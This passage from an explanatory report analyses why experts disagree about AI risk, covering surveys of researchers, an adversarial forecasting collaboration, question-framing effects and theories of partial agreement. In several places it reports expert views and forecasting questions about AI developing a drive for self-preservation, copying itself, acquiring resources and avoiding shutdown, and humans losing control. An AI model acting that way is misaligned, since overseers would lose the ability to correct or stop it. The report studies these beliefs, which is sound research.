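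The panel may have rejected self-regulation so strongly partly because few of its members came from industry. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given the panel more faith in formal regulation.

### Do people disagree because they don't know the arguments?

Field tested this idea in his survey. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. He told them all that AGI meant AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, so competing definitions should explain little of the spread in their answers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including these:

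| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

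The safety researchers stand out, but there were very few of them. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven took part.

Experts could agree with the statement that had 77% support and still disagree about how much to worry. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. These experts may think that researchers should worry about catastrophe, but less than some researchers do.

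Field found that the answers formed two clusters. In one, experts saw AI as a controllable tool that would have no goals of its own and could be turned off, and they considered the risks overstated. In the other, they saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive for self-preservation. This does not prove that experts fall into two separate camps, because their beliefs would also be correlated if they were spread evenly between the two views. Field also counted fairly weak correlations, from 0.25 upwards, as links between beliefs.

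Field also asked how well people knew certain terms from AI safety. Most (63%) had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

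The evidence for this is modest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and considering the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its safety. The questions also tested vocabulary, and many respondents accepted the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term, since 51% expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning.

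Field's experiment was a more direct test. He randomly gave each person one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the texts had an effect. 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed anything but a large change. Five minutes of reading is also a weak test of what a thorough education in the subject might do.

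McLean's interviewees all knew the subject well and took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, but they disagreed about how it might arise and what to do about it. Seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, while two argued against it. Seven emphasised regulation, and two were unenthusiastic about it. Three wanted to slow AI development, but Turner opposed proposals for a pause, which he considered a panicked response to baseless threats. These are minimum counts because not every topic came up in every interview. The sample included no one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential and notably pessimistic group, so the full range of opinion was probably wider.

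### How much of the gap could evidence close?

The Forecasting Research Institute's project, an adversarial collaboration, gave opponents far more time with each other's arguments. In this method, people who disagree learn to describe each other's views fairly and then look for evidence that would change their minds. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had each put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. Most of the worried group were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the field, some of them recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups does not measure how divided experts are in general.

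For eight weeks, the sceptics and the worried participants read, debated online and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six people in the worried group lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI, not to anything the sceptics had said.

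By then, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments can't explain much of the remaining disagreement. This result isn't unusual for an adversarial collaboration. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which covers such projects in general, only about 34% of the scholars reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted, while 24% reported no change and 41% found the question too complicated for a simple answer.

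The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which for this project meant questions that events would mostly settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks, the organisers turned roughly 11 of the best into forecasting questions, on which each participant spent about ten minutes. Four of these 33 questions went on to a round in which participants spent about an hour on each.

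For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a particular event at 20%. If the event happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. If her views are consistent, the weighted average of these must equal her original estimate, and it does (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). On average, she expects finding out whether the event happens to move her estimate by 7.5 percentage points, up or down. An event that would greatly raise her estimate but has a one in a thousand chance of happening would be a much weaker crux, because finding out would probably change her estimate very little.

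One of the best cruxes was whether, by 2030, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. If nobody found these abilities after years of progress, the worried group would become somewhat less worried. Yet for the typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The near-term economic effects of AI, though often debated, did not look like a strong crux.

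The two groups also needed different evidence to change their minds. The questions most likely to sway the worried participants were mostly about research on aligning AI with human intentions, while those most likely to sway the sceptics were mostly about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. Investigating one group's questions would therefore often not persuade the other. Both groups, however, regarded a change of mind among their own peers as highly informative.

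Much of the disagreement was about timing and which outcomes count. To qualify as an existential catastrophe, an event had to cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A world in which AI permanently ruled over billions of unhappy people would not qualify. When participants considered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low well-being, the median probabilities were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Broadening the definition alone still left a large gap. The median probabilities that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100 were 32% for the worried group and 1% for the sceptics.

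The remaining disagreement was largely about starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. This difference doesn't fit neatly under definitions, expectations, values or familiarity with the arguments. It resembles a difference in expectations, but people who disagree about what counts as good evidence can draw different lessons from the same events.

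A large gap in probabilities does not always lead to disagreement about policy. One sceptic saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, since both were far too high.

### Which divisions could narrow?

Most of the five divisions have more than one cause, so the classification below is a matter of judgement:

| Question | Main causes | What could narrow it | What might remain |
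|---|---|---|---|
| How soon will AI match people at most work? | Expectations, definitions | Agreed tests, repeated over time | Disagreement about the consequences |
| Could loss of control be catastrophic? | Expectations, trust in theory | Demonstrations of dangerous abilities, or years without any | Different starting assumptions |
| Should companies release powerful models openly? | Expectations, values | Measurements of how much they help attackers and small competitors | How to weigh security against equality |
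| Is AGI a coherent concept? | Definitions | A stated definition for each use | Which definition deserves the name |
| Should present or later harms come first? | Values, expectations | Better estimates of the later harms | How much future people and small chances should count |

Disagreement about loss of control is especially hard to settle with evidence. The most convincing evidence would be a disaster, but worried experts mainly argue that there may be no second chance after one. Useful evidence therefore has to come from tests and smaller failures, which leave more room for interpretation.

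Experts need a shared definition of AGI before they can compare their forecasts of it, or of anything that depends on it. They don't have to agree on the best definition, because they can all answer for several, such as "does most office work" and "outperforms the best scientists", and see whether they still disagree.

Some disputes would remain even if experts agreed on all the facts. Koçak and colleagues compared Sam Altman's views on AI and jobs with those of the investor Ray Dalio. Both expect AI to eliminate some jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will be concentrated and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. Evidence could answer those two questions, but not the third one they disagree about, which is whether a change that benefits people on average justifies the loss of stability.

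The clearest disagreement is over AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, cites measured reductions in loneliness among people who use them. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman questions whether feeling less lonely with an artificial partner is what people wanted in the first place, though he doesn't dispute the measurements.

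## How much do wording and format change the answers?

Some of the disagreement in a survey comes from how its questions are asked. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording, format or context when its substance stays the same. When two versions of a question get different answers, the gap is a framing effect if no one with consistent beliefs could give both answers; otherwise, the versions may mean different things.

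For example, someone can support a six-month pause in AI development and oppose a permanent ban without contradicting herself. But she does contradict herself if she gives an event a 30% chance of happening within 20 years and also says it will take 20 years for that chance to reach 50%.

### One forecast in two formats

AI Impacts, a research group, has tested the effects of framing in its surveys of AI researchers since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which had 352 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, analyses the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which had 738 and 2,778 respondents.

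The organisers write several versions of a question and randomly assign each respondent to one. The groups should then hold similar views on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the differences between the versions must be the cause.

The main forecast is about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents got a fixed-years format, in which they usually estimated how likely this was within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half got a fixed-probabilities format, in which they estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Each respondent kept the same format throughout the survey to avoid confusion.

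Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve of probability over time to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. If someone answers 10%, 30% and 60% for the three dates, their curve crosses 50% a little before year 40. The researchers can compare that year with the answers of people who were asked directly for the year when the probability reaches 50%.

In 2023, the averaged curve reached 50% after 34 years in the fixed-years group and after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group. The forecast was therefore about 2057 or 2040, depending only on the format. The fixed-years format had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

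Nobody could consistently hold both views, so this is a framing effect in the strict sense. One possible cause is that a list of dates running to 50 years makes a long wait seem normal, while the other format suggests no dates. Grace and colleagues give the two formats equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, a preprint of the same paper). The combined forecast is the often-quoted 2047, or 24 years, which neither group gave.

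The gap of 17 years between formats is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That movement is still good evidence of a change in opinion, because both surveys used the same mix of formats. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high will still show whether somebody has lost weight. (The 2023 survey invited authors from six publication venues and the 2022 survey from only two, but respondents from the original two had much the same views as the rest.)

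*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey that used both formats with 289 researchers. It produced a combined date of 2060, which varied somewhat depending on how analysts combined the answers.

All these forecasts are now out of date, because AI has advanced so much since researchers gave them. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but the organisation's October 2025 *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still used the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The framing gaps remain relevant because surveys still use these formats. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), for instance, gives some respondents fixed dates and others fixed probabilities when it asks when AI might have experiences of its own.

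### Every task or every occupation?

The same surveys ask when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it has been many decades later each time:

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
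|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. If both questions describe the same event, framing changes the answers about four times as much as format does.

But the questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that they expected to be among the last replaced. Thinking about a hard case might correct a careless forecast, or it might distort the forecast by fixing attention on the hardest job.

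Grace and colleagues suggest two further explanations in their preprint, based partly on their experience of testing the questions. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". They may also have estimated when employers would replace workers, although the question told them to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The second misreading is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but the question explicitly excluded deployment. (Language models drafted most of their report, and human researchers checked it.) The later date is consistent for anyone who reads the question this way, since companies can take decades to adopt a technology that already works.

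Organisers could separate these explanations by removing the differences one at a time. They could add the assumption about science for half the people who get the occupations question, and let half of each group skip the four example jobs. If the gap stayed large in all four groups, neither difference would explain much of it.

Grace and colleagues also collected indirect evidence by asking researchers how much of the remaining distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they entered it. At that pace, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years from the question about tasks than to the 93 years from the question about occupations. But each researcher judged only one area, and the calculation doesn't account for any acceleration.

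### Four questions about extinction

The 2023 survey asked nearly everyone how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humanity in the long run. They divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each person also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random:

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Share who gave at least 10% | Median |
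|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcomes, as one of five | 2,704 | 38% | 5% |
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or something similar | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| Future AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

The 100-year limit changes the meaning of the question. A catastrophe is less likely within a century than at any time, so the fall from 47% to 41% is what we would expect if people answered consistently.

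The higher estimates for the version about control are harder to explain. Loss of control is only one way for AI advances to cause extinction, so this version should get lower estimates than the general one. Naming a cause may have raised the estimates by making the disaster easier to imagine. However, the gap is only four percentage points. Even if the wording had no effect, two random groups of these sizes would differ by that much about one time in ten.

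The medians exaggerate the difference. When slightly more than half of respondents give 10% or more, the median is at least 10%. When slightly fewer than half do, it drops to 5%, the next most common answer below that. A newspaper could therefore report that one wording doubled the risk, although only a few more respondents in every hundred had answered 10% or more.

The three direct questions were about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents gave to extinction itself, and that some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. It is therefore inaccurate to summarize the results as "AI researchers see a 5% risk of extinction".

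A weaker claim holds for every wording: the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction.

Some changes in wording make no difference. When Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, they gave half the respondents a definition of the field with four examples and gave the other half the same definition with a fifth example, about biased AI. The results were the same, so they combined the groups.

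### Very small probabilities

The largest framing effect in this field comes from an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, which first asked 912 college graduates for probabilities as percentages. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample a list of unlikely events and their odds. A person's lifetime chance of dying from lightning, for example, is about 1 in 300,000, and a random newborn's chance of becoming US president is about 1 in 10 million. The participants then filled in the X in "1 in X" for the same disasters. These were the median answers:

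| Event by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples | Second answer is lower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With a world population of 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270. A government that compared costs and benefits would reach very different conclusions from the two estimates, although both came from the same sample of people.

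The institute changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The format may account for a little of the difference. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) explains that people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". Someone who wants to express mild concern might therefore choose longer odds when answering in the form "1 in X". But this effect is unlikely to explain a factor of 600,000. To separate the effects of format and examples, the institute would need four groups: percentages with and without examples, and odds with and without examples.

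The examples clearly had some influence. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a further test in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), a podcast interview. The institute removed the lowest odds from the list, and several people then chose the lowest odds that remained. Karger thought these people might be very bad at judging small probabilities, or might just be saying that the risk is tiny. In either case, their answers depended on the lowest odds the organisers listed.

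Answers given as percentages aren't necessarily better. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at "maybe like 15%". Someone who considers 15% low may have had little practice with probabilities below 1%, which rarely come up in daily life.

Examples can also make estimates more accurate. During the podcast, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was less than one in a million. After Karger told her the odds of being killed by lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, which is closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. The example raised her estimate, so examples don't always push people towards tiny numbers. One accurate guess is weak evidence, though, and estimates of extinction risk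 can't be checked against a known figure.

When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, the institute had not tried this on experts or superforecasters. It was running a larger experiment on events with known odds, such as deaths from lightning. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others.

AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers' median of 5% also stands for a much smaller number, and gives several reasons. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%. Many researchers gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if those answers also stood for tiny numbers. The effect had been seen only once, and the lower answers may not be the better ones. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave similar or slightly higher estimates than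 the others. If exposure to other unlikely events lowered people's estimates, one would expect their estimates to be lower.

The argument about typing 0% or 1% is reasonable, but Khan's answer shows that an intelligent person can give a much larger number for a risk she considers low. The argument about people who have thought a lot is weaker than it looks, because people who worry about AI have more reason to think about it. AI researchers are probably less easily swayed than the general public, since most of them use probabilities at work. But even an effect a thousand times weaker than the experiment's would divide their estimates by 600. Until somebody runs the experiment on experts, the 5% is better evidence that they take the risk seriously than of its size.

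### Policies with and without a price

Many surveys ask people whether they agree with a statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey at Harvard University, asks whether keeping AI from wiping out humanity "should be a global priority", as with pandemics and nuclear war. The wording comes from a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety. The statement is easy to agree with because it doesn't mention what anyone would have to give up, and a minister with a fixed budget would want to know which other programme should lose money.

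In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 70% thought society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. More safety research seems to have no downside, but any choice of speed means giving up either some safety or some of AI's benefits.

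The survey summarised Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. More than half the respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

People can hold all these views consistently, so the answers differ because the questions differ in meaning, not because of their framing. But an official who saw only the 70% would expect much more agreement about policy than one who saw the answers about speed.

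A proper test would ask the whole panel about the same policy but mention its downside to only a random half. For example, one half could rate the statement that AI labs should allow outside audits, while the other half chooses between no audits and audits that delay every new model by three months. The published results of the AI Impacts surveys don't include a test like this, and the OECD's experts all rated the same list of items, which mentioned no downsides.

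#### Control, ban, pause and licence

"Control" could mean almost any rule. A ban forbids an activity, usually with no end date, while a pause forbids it temporarily. A licence allows it on certain conditions. If more experts support licences than bans, they may just prefer the milder policy.

The labels can also overlap. Suppose a law barred companies from training a model above a certain size until a regulator had approved its safety tests. Supporters could call this a licence and opponents a ban with exceptions, and it would work as a pause for any company still waiting for approval. To measure the effect of the label, organisers would show everyone the same description of the law and randomly vary only its name. Any gap in support would be a framing effect.

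The OECD summary of the September 2023 meeting compares a full ban with more controlled release and leaves out the options in between. Nobody varied the wording in that discussion, so we can't infer from the experts' apparent preference how they would have reacted to a temporary or conditional ban.

#### Risks beside benefits

When AI researchers divided 100% probability among good and bad outcomes, 38% of them gave at least 10% to the extremely bad ones. Between 41% and 51% gave at least 10% when the questions mentioned only extinction or disempowerment. One would expect the first question to produce the higher figure, since "extremely bad" covers more outcomes and that question also told people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist.

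Seeing the benefits next to the risks may have made people less pessimistic, but the comparison does not isolate this effect. The same people answered both kinds of question, always with the direct one later, and dividing 100% among five outcomes is a different task from giving a single probability.

The 2023 survey allows a better test of question order. A random half of respondents rated eleven worrying scenarios, from deepfakes to catastrophes caused by badly chosen goals, before judging the overall outcome, while the other half judged the outcome without rating the scenarios. Grace and colleagues published the anonymised data, so anyone could check whether thinking about the scenarios first made people gloomier.

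Asking only whether good or bad outcomes are more likely would also hide the risk that many optimists see. 68% of the researchers considered good outcomes more likely, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

#### What will governments do in the meantime?

An expert can't estimate the danger from AI without assuming something about future policy. The AI Impacts questions on extinction leave this assumption to the respondent. Suppose two experts agree that the chance of disaster is 20% without regulation and 2% with it. If one thinks regulation is 50% likely and the other thinks it is 90% likely, their overall estimates will be 11% and 3.8%. They would seem to disagree about AI, but their estimates differ only because they disagree about how likely regulation is.

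The Harvard survey reuses the first of the direct questions but adds the assumption that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". With that assumption, both experts should answer about 20%. The MIT and Queensland Delphi study collected estimates under two policy scenarios, so readers could see the difference. Sarma and colleagues recommend more conditional forecasts like these, covering different investment and diplomatic choices as well as regulation.

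The Harvard survey also changed the answer format to seven ranges, the lowest of which is "Under 5%", described as "very unlikely or impossible". Someone who believes 4% and someone who believes one in a million would choose the same answer, although the first estimate is 40,000 times higher. The next range, from 5% to 20%, is labeled "unlikely", so people may choose it for the word instead of the number. These changes make the results hard to compare with those of the AI Impacts surveys, which also had different respondents.

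### What did the OECD scales measure?

The OECD's importance scale mixed the size of an impact with its probability. Grace and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their question about worrying scenarios.

The OECD question also asked about a third thing, how important it was for governments to focus on the item. Suppose AI is very likely to speed up the discovery of new medicines, and drug companies will pursue this without any help. One expert might give this benefit a 9 because it is huge and probable, while another who agrees about that might give it a 3 because governments don't need to do much.

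This could help explain why risks scored somewhat higher than benefits, a difference that some members attributed to familiarity. People also rely on governments more to prevent disasters than to invent things, so experts who considered the benefits just as important could still have scored them lower.

The actionability scale assumed political will but left it unclear what counts as success. The guidance refers both to making "a significant impact" and to "effectively implementing solutions". Two experts could follow it and still give very different scores to, for example, a moratorium on training very large models in a group of like-minded countries. One might give it a 9 because, with enough political will, these countries could pass the necessary laws within months. The other might agree about the laws but give it a 3 because she expects companies in other countries to carry on training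 such models.

A score of 5 is also ambiguous. It can mean that success would be partial or uncertain, would need unusual resources, or would need a high level of global cooperation. A government would respond to each differently. Some members of the group wanted to rate funding separately and add a question about whether cities, businesses and communities would adopt a solution.

Members also pointed out that expected impacts depend on assumptions about human behaviour. Someone who expects workers to learn new skills quickly will see less danger in automation than someone who expects their skills to stay the same. The guidance did not specify which to assume, so differing assumptions may have increased the variance in answers to some items.

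The way organisers collect items can strengthen or weaken the suspected pull towards familiar topics, though this pull isn't strictly a framing effect, because everybody saw the same wording. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), a survey of about 1,500 British adults, notes that whether to ask people to recall risks or to rate a list depends on what the researcher wants to know. Recall shows which risks are already on people's minds, while a list shows what people think of a risk once it is pointed out to them, so a list should give obscure items a better chance.

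The OECD used a list, but many of its items came from earlier discussions and the members' own suggestions, so familiar topics may have had an advantage from the start. The list also had twice as many risks as benefits. The staff could have asked members how well they knew each topic and checked whether the unfamiliar ones scored lower. That result would show which scores to examine more closely, but it would not prove bias, because important topics also tend to become well known.

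Members suggested describing a handful of possible futures to help people think beyond what they already knew. The staff built these futures from the highest-scoring items, so if familiarity had raised those scores, it would have shaped the futures too.

### Checks that organisers can use

Random assignment is the only one of these checks that measures a framing effect directly. Comparing separate surveys is a poor substitute, as an example from Grace and colleagues shows. They look at what people said about AI and jobs in four surveys, the first three of them polls of the public or of voters:

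| Survey | What it asked about | Share who expected it or were concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI reducing the total number of jobs | 75% |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris | Mass unemployment | 68% |
| YouGov | Replacement of jobs | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Near-full automation leaving most people economically powerless | 47% |

Grace and colleagues suggest that more people accept the milder descriptions. The top and bottom rows fit this, but "mass unemployment" sounds worse than "replacement of jobs" and still got a higher figure. The surveys had different respondents, and Gallup asked what people expected while the others asked what concerned them. Any of these differences could explain why the figures vary.

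Random assignment needs a lot of people. With about 1,350 in each group, a gap of four percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. If the OECD had divided its 54 experts into two groups of 27, the gap would have had to be about 27 points to be as unlikely. A small panel could instead answer both versions several weeks apart, although some members would remember their first answers and try to be consistent. Organisers could also test the wordings beforehand on a larger group with similar training.

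In test interviews, people take the survey while explaining aloud what they think each question means. AI Impacts uses this method to improve its questions. It needs only a few volunteers and can uncover problems that wouldn't show up in the statistics, such as an expert reading "actionable" as "easy to pass into law". The interviews don't guarantee that the final wording will work, as the confusion between feasibility and adoption shows.

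Asking people about both a statement and its reverse can reveal a habit of agreeing. Suppose 70% of a panel agrees that labs should stop training a model if it fails a safety test, and 45% of it agrees that labs should be free to continue. The figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of the panel must have agreed with both statements. Some of these people may have had a different test in mind for each statement, and organisers could check this in follow-up interviews. In a large survey, organisers can give each version to a random half of the respondents, so that nobody notices the contradiction and corrects it.

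*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends presenting a figure in more than one format, such as 5% and 5 out of every 100 people. Researchers could show each expert her estimate in a second format and ask whether she still agrees with it. An expert who gave a catastrophe a 2% chance might change her mind after seeing it written as "1 in 50".

Finally, organisers should report the results of every version as well as the combined figure. The summary of the 2023 AI Impacts survey gives the dates for both tasks and occupations, and a range of 38% to 51% for the share of researchers who see at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction. But its 2047 date combines the two forecasting formats, and readers have to look further into the paper for the separate results of 17 and 34 years. Publishing the data also helps. According to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert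 Survey on Progress in AI*, Tom Adamczewski has reanalysed the survey and released his code, so anyone who would weight the formats differently can calculate a new date.

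## Why are divisive questions reported in general terms, and what is lost?

When a panel agrees on an aim but not on how to pursue it, the organisers have to decide how much detail to publish. In September 2023, several members of the OECD's expert group advised keeping the group's consensus general, because AI's specific impacts were more divisive. Keeping it general can help a mixed group get something done, but it can also leave out what a government most needs to know.

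### What are general statements good for?

General statements let people with opposing views work together. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) lists using scenarios to test regulation and speeding up international agreements to manage AI's harms among the group's points of convergence. Yet some members thought that governments tend to regulate too early, on the basis of hypothetical harms. People who fear weak rules and people who fear hasty ones can both want to test rules against scenarios first. They might never have started working together if they had first had to agree on whether there was too much regulation or too little.

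A general statement also gives governments something to build on. In November 2023, governments including those of America and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit on AI safety in Britain. Robert Trager, who directs a research programme on AI governance at Oxford, said in Oxford Sparks' *Leading AI nations convene for day one of the UK AI Summit* (2023) that they seemed to have agreed on principles for cooperation but not on a roadmap. Still, the summit led to an international scientific report on AI safety, which might have been much harder to arrange if the governments had needed to agree on a treaty first.

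Vague wording can reflect what experts know more accurately than a number. If they don't know how large a model has to be before it becomes dangerous, a precise figure would suggest knowledge they don't have. It would also go out of date as developers found ways to get the same abilities from smaller models. A statement like "Governments should control dangerous models" will last much longer, partly because agreeing with it doesn't commit anyone to a specific policy.

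### Agreement without a shared theory

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known defence of leaving things unsettled. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he asks how law is possible among people who disagree sharply about basic values. He answers that they reach "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they agree on something without agreeing on all the more general principles behind it or all the specific cases it covers.

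He quotes Stephen Breyer on the commission that wrote America's sentencing guidelines. Breyer explained that the commission relied on past practice because there were good arguments for conflicting approaches. He said that if you ask your friends to rank all crimes by how much punishment each deserves, their lists won't match.

Sunstein describes three forms of incomplete agreement:

| What people agree on | What they leave open | Example |
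|---|---|---|
| A general principle | What it requires in particular cases | Murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion |
| A mid-level rule | Both the theory behind it and some of the cases | A government may restrict speech only if there is a clear and present danger |
| A particular result, with a narrow reason for it | The theory behind it | The law should protect endangered species |

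Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, is mainly interested in agreement on results. One person may want to protect endangered species because humans have duties to nature, another because the species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They can support the same law without settling which of them is right. Sunstein says that when lawyers disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

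The OECD members gave the opposite advice. They wanted to keep to the abstraction because the particulars were divisive, so their agreement is on a general principle. Sunstein accepts that such agreements are common, and he notes that the philosopher John Rawls was more interested in them than he was. But agreeing on a principle settles less than agreeing on a particular case. Judges who agree that a driver broke a 60 mph speed limit can decide the case even if they disagree about what punishment is for, while experts who agree that governments should control dangerous models still have to decide what should happen to any given model.

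An agreement on a principle can still have large practical effects if somebody has the authority to fill in the details. Sunstein observes that American legislators could often create large regulatory agencies only because they settled for words such as "feasible", "reasonable" or "a margin of safety". Officials who had not taken part in the agreement then had to work out what the words meant. The OECD group could only advise, so no officials had the job of turning its general statements into rules.

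Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They were concerned about the division between researchers who emphasise near-term problems and those who emphasise long-term ones, and proposed that the two groups cooperate on selected policies that serve both while keeping their own perspectives. For example, one researcher might worry about biased hiring software and another about engineered viruses, but both could support a law that gives outside auditors access to AI models.

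This is an argument for finding specific measures that people support for different reasons, so it offers only limited support for keeping a consensus general. The OECD members agreed that governments should plan for AGI even though they differed on how likely it is, which is closer to what Stix and Maas had in mind.

The theory is also difficult to carry over from law to AI. Sunstein was mostly thinking of disagreements about values, which a court can't resolve and may prefer to avoid out of respect for people's deepest commitments. Koçak and colleagues conclude that disagreements about AI risk are mainly about causes, forecasts and concepts such as intelligence and control, not about morality. (They analysed public statements, which may not match people's private reasoning.) Two engineers can build a bridge together while disagreeing about why human life is valuable, but they need to agree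 on whether the bridge will stand up. If experts leave a factual question open for the sake of harmony, governments may not notice that it needs investigating.

### Can shared words hide opposed policies?

In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*. The guidelines converged on five principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But they differed substantially on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice.

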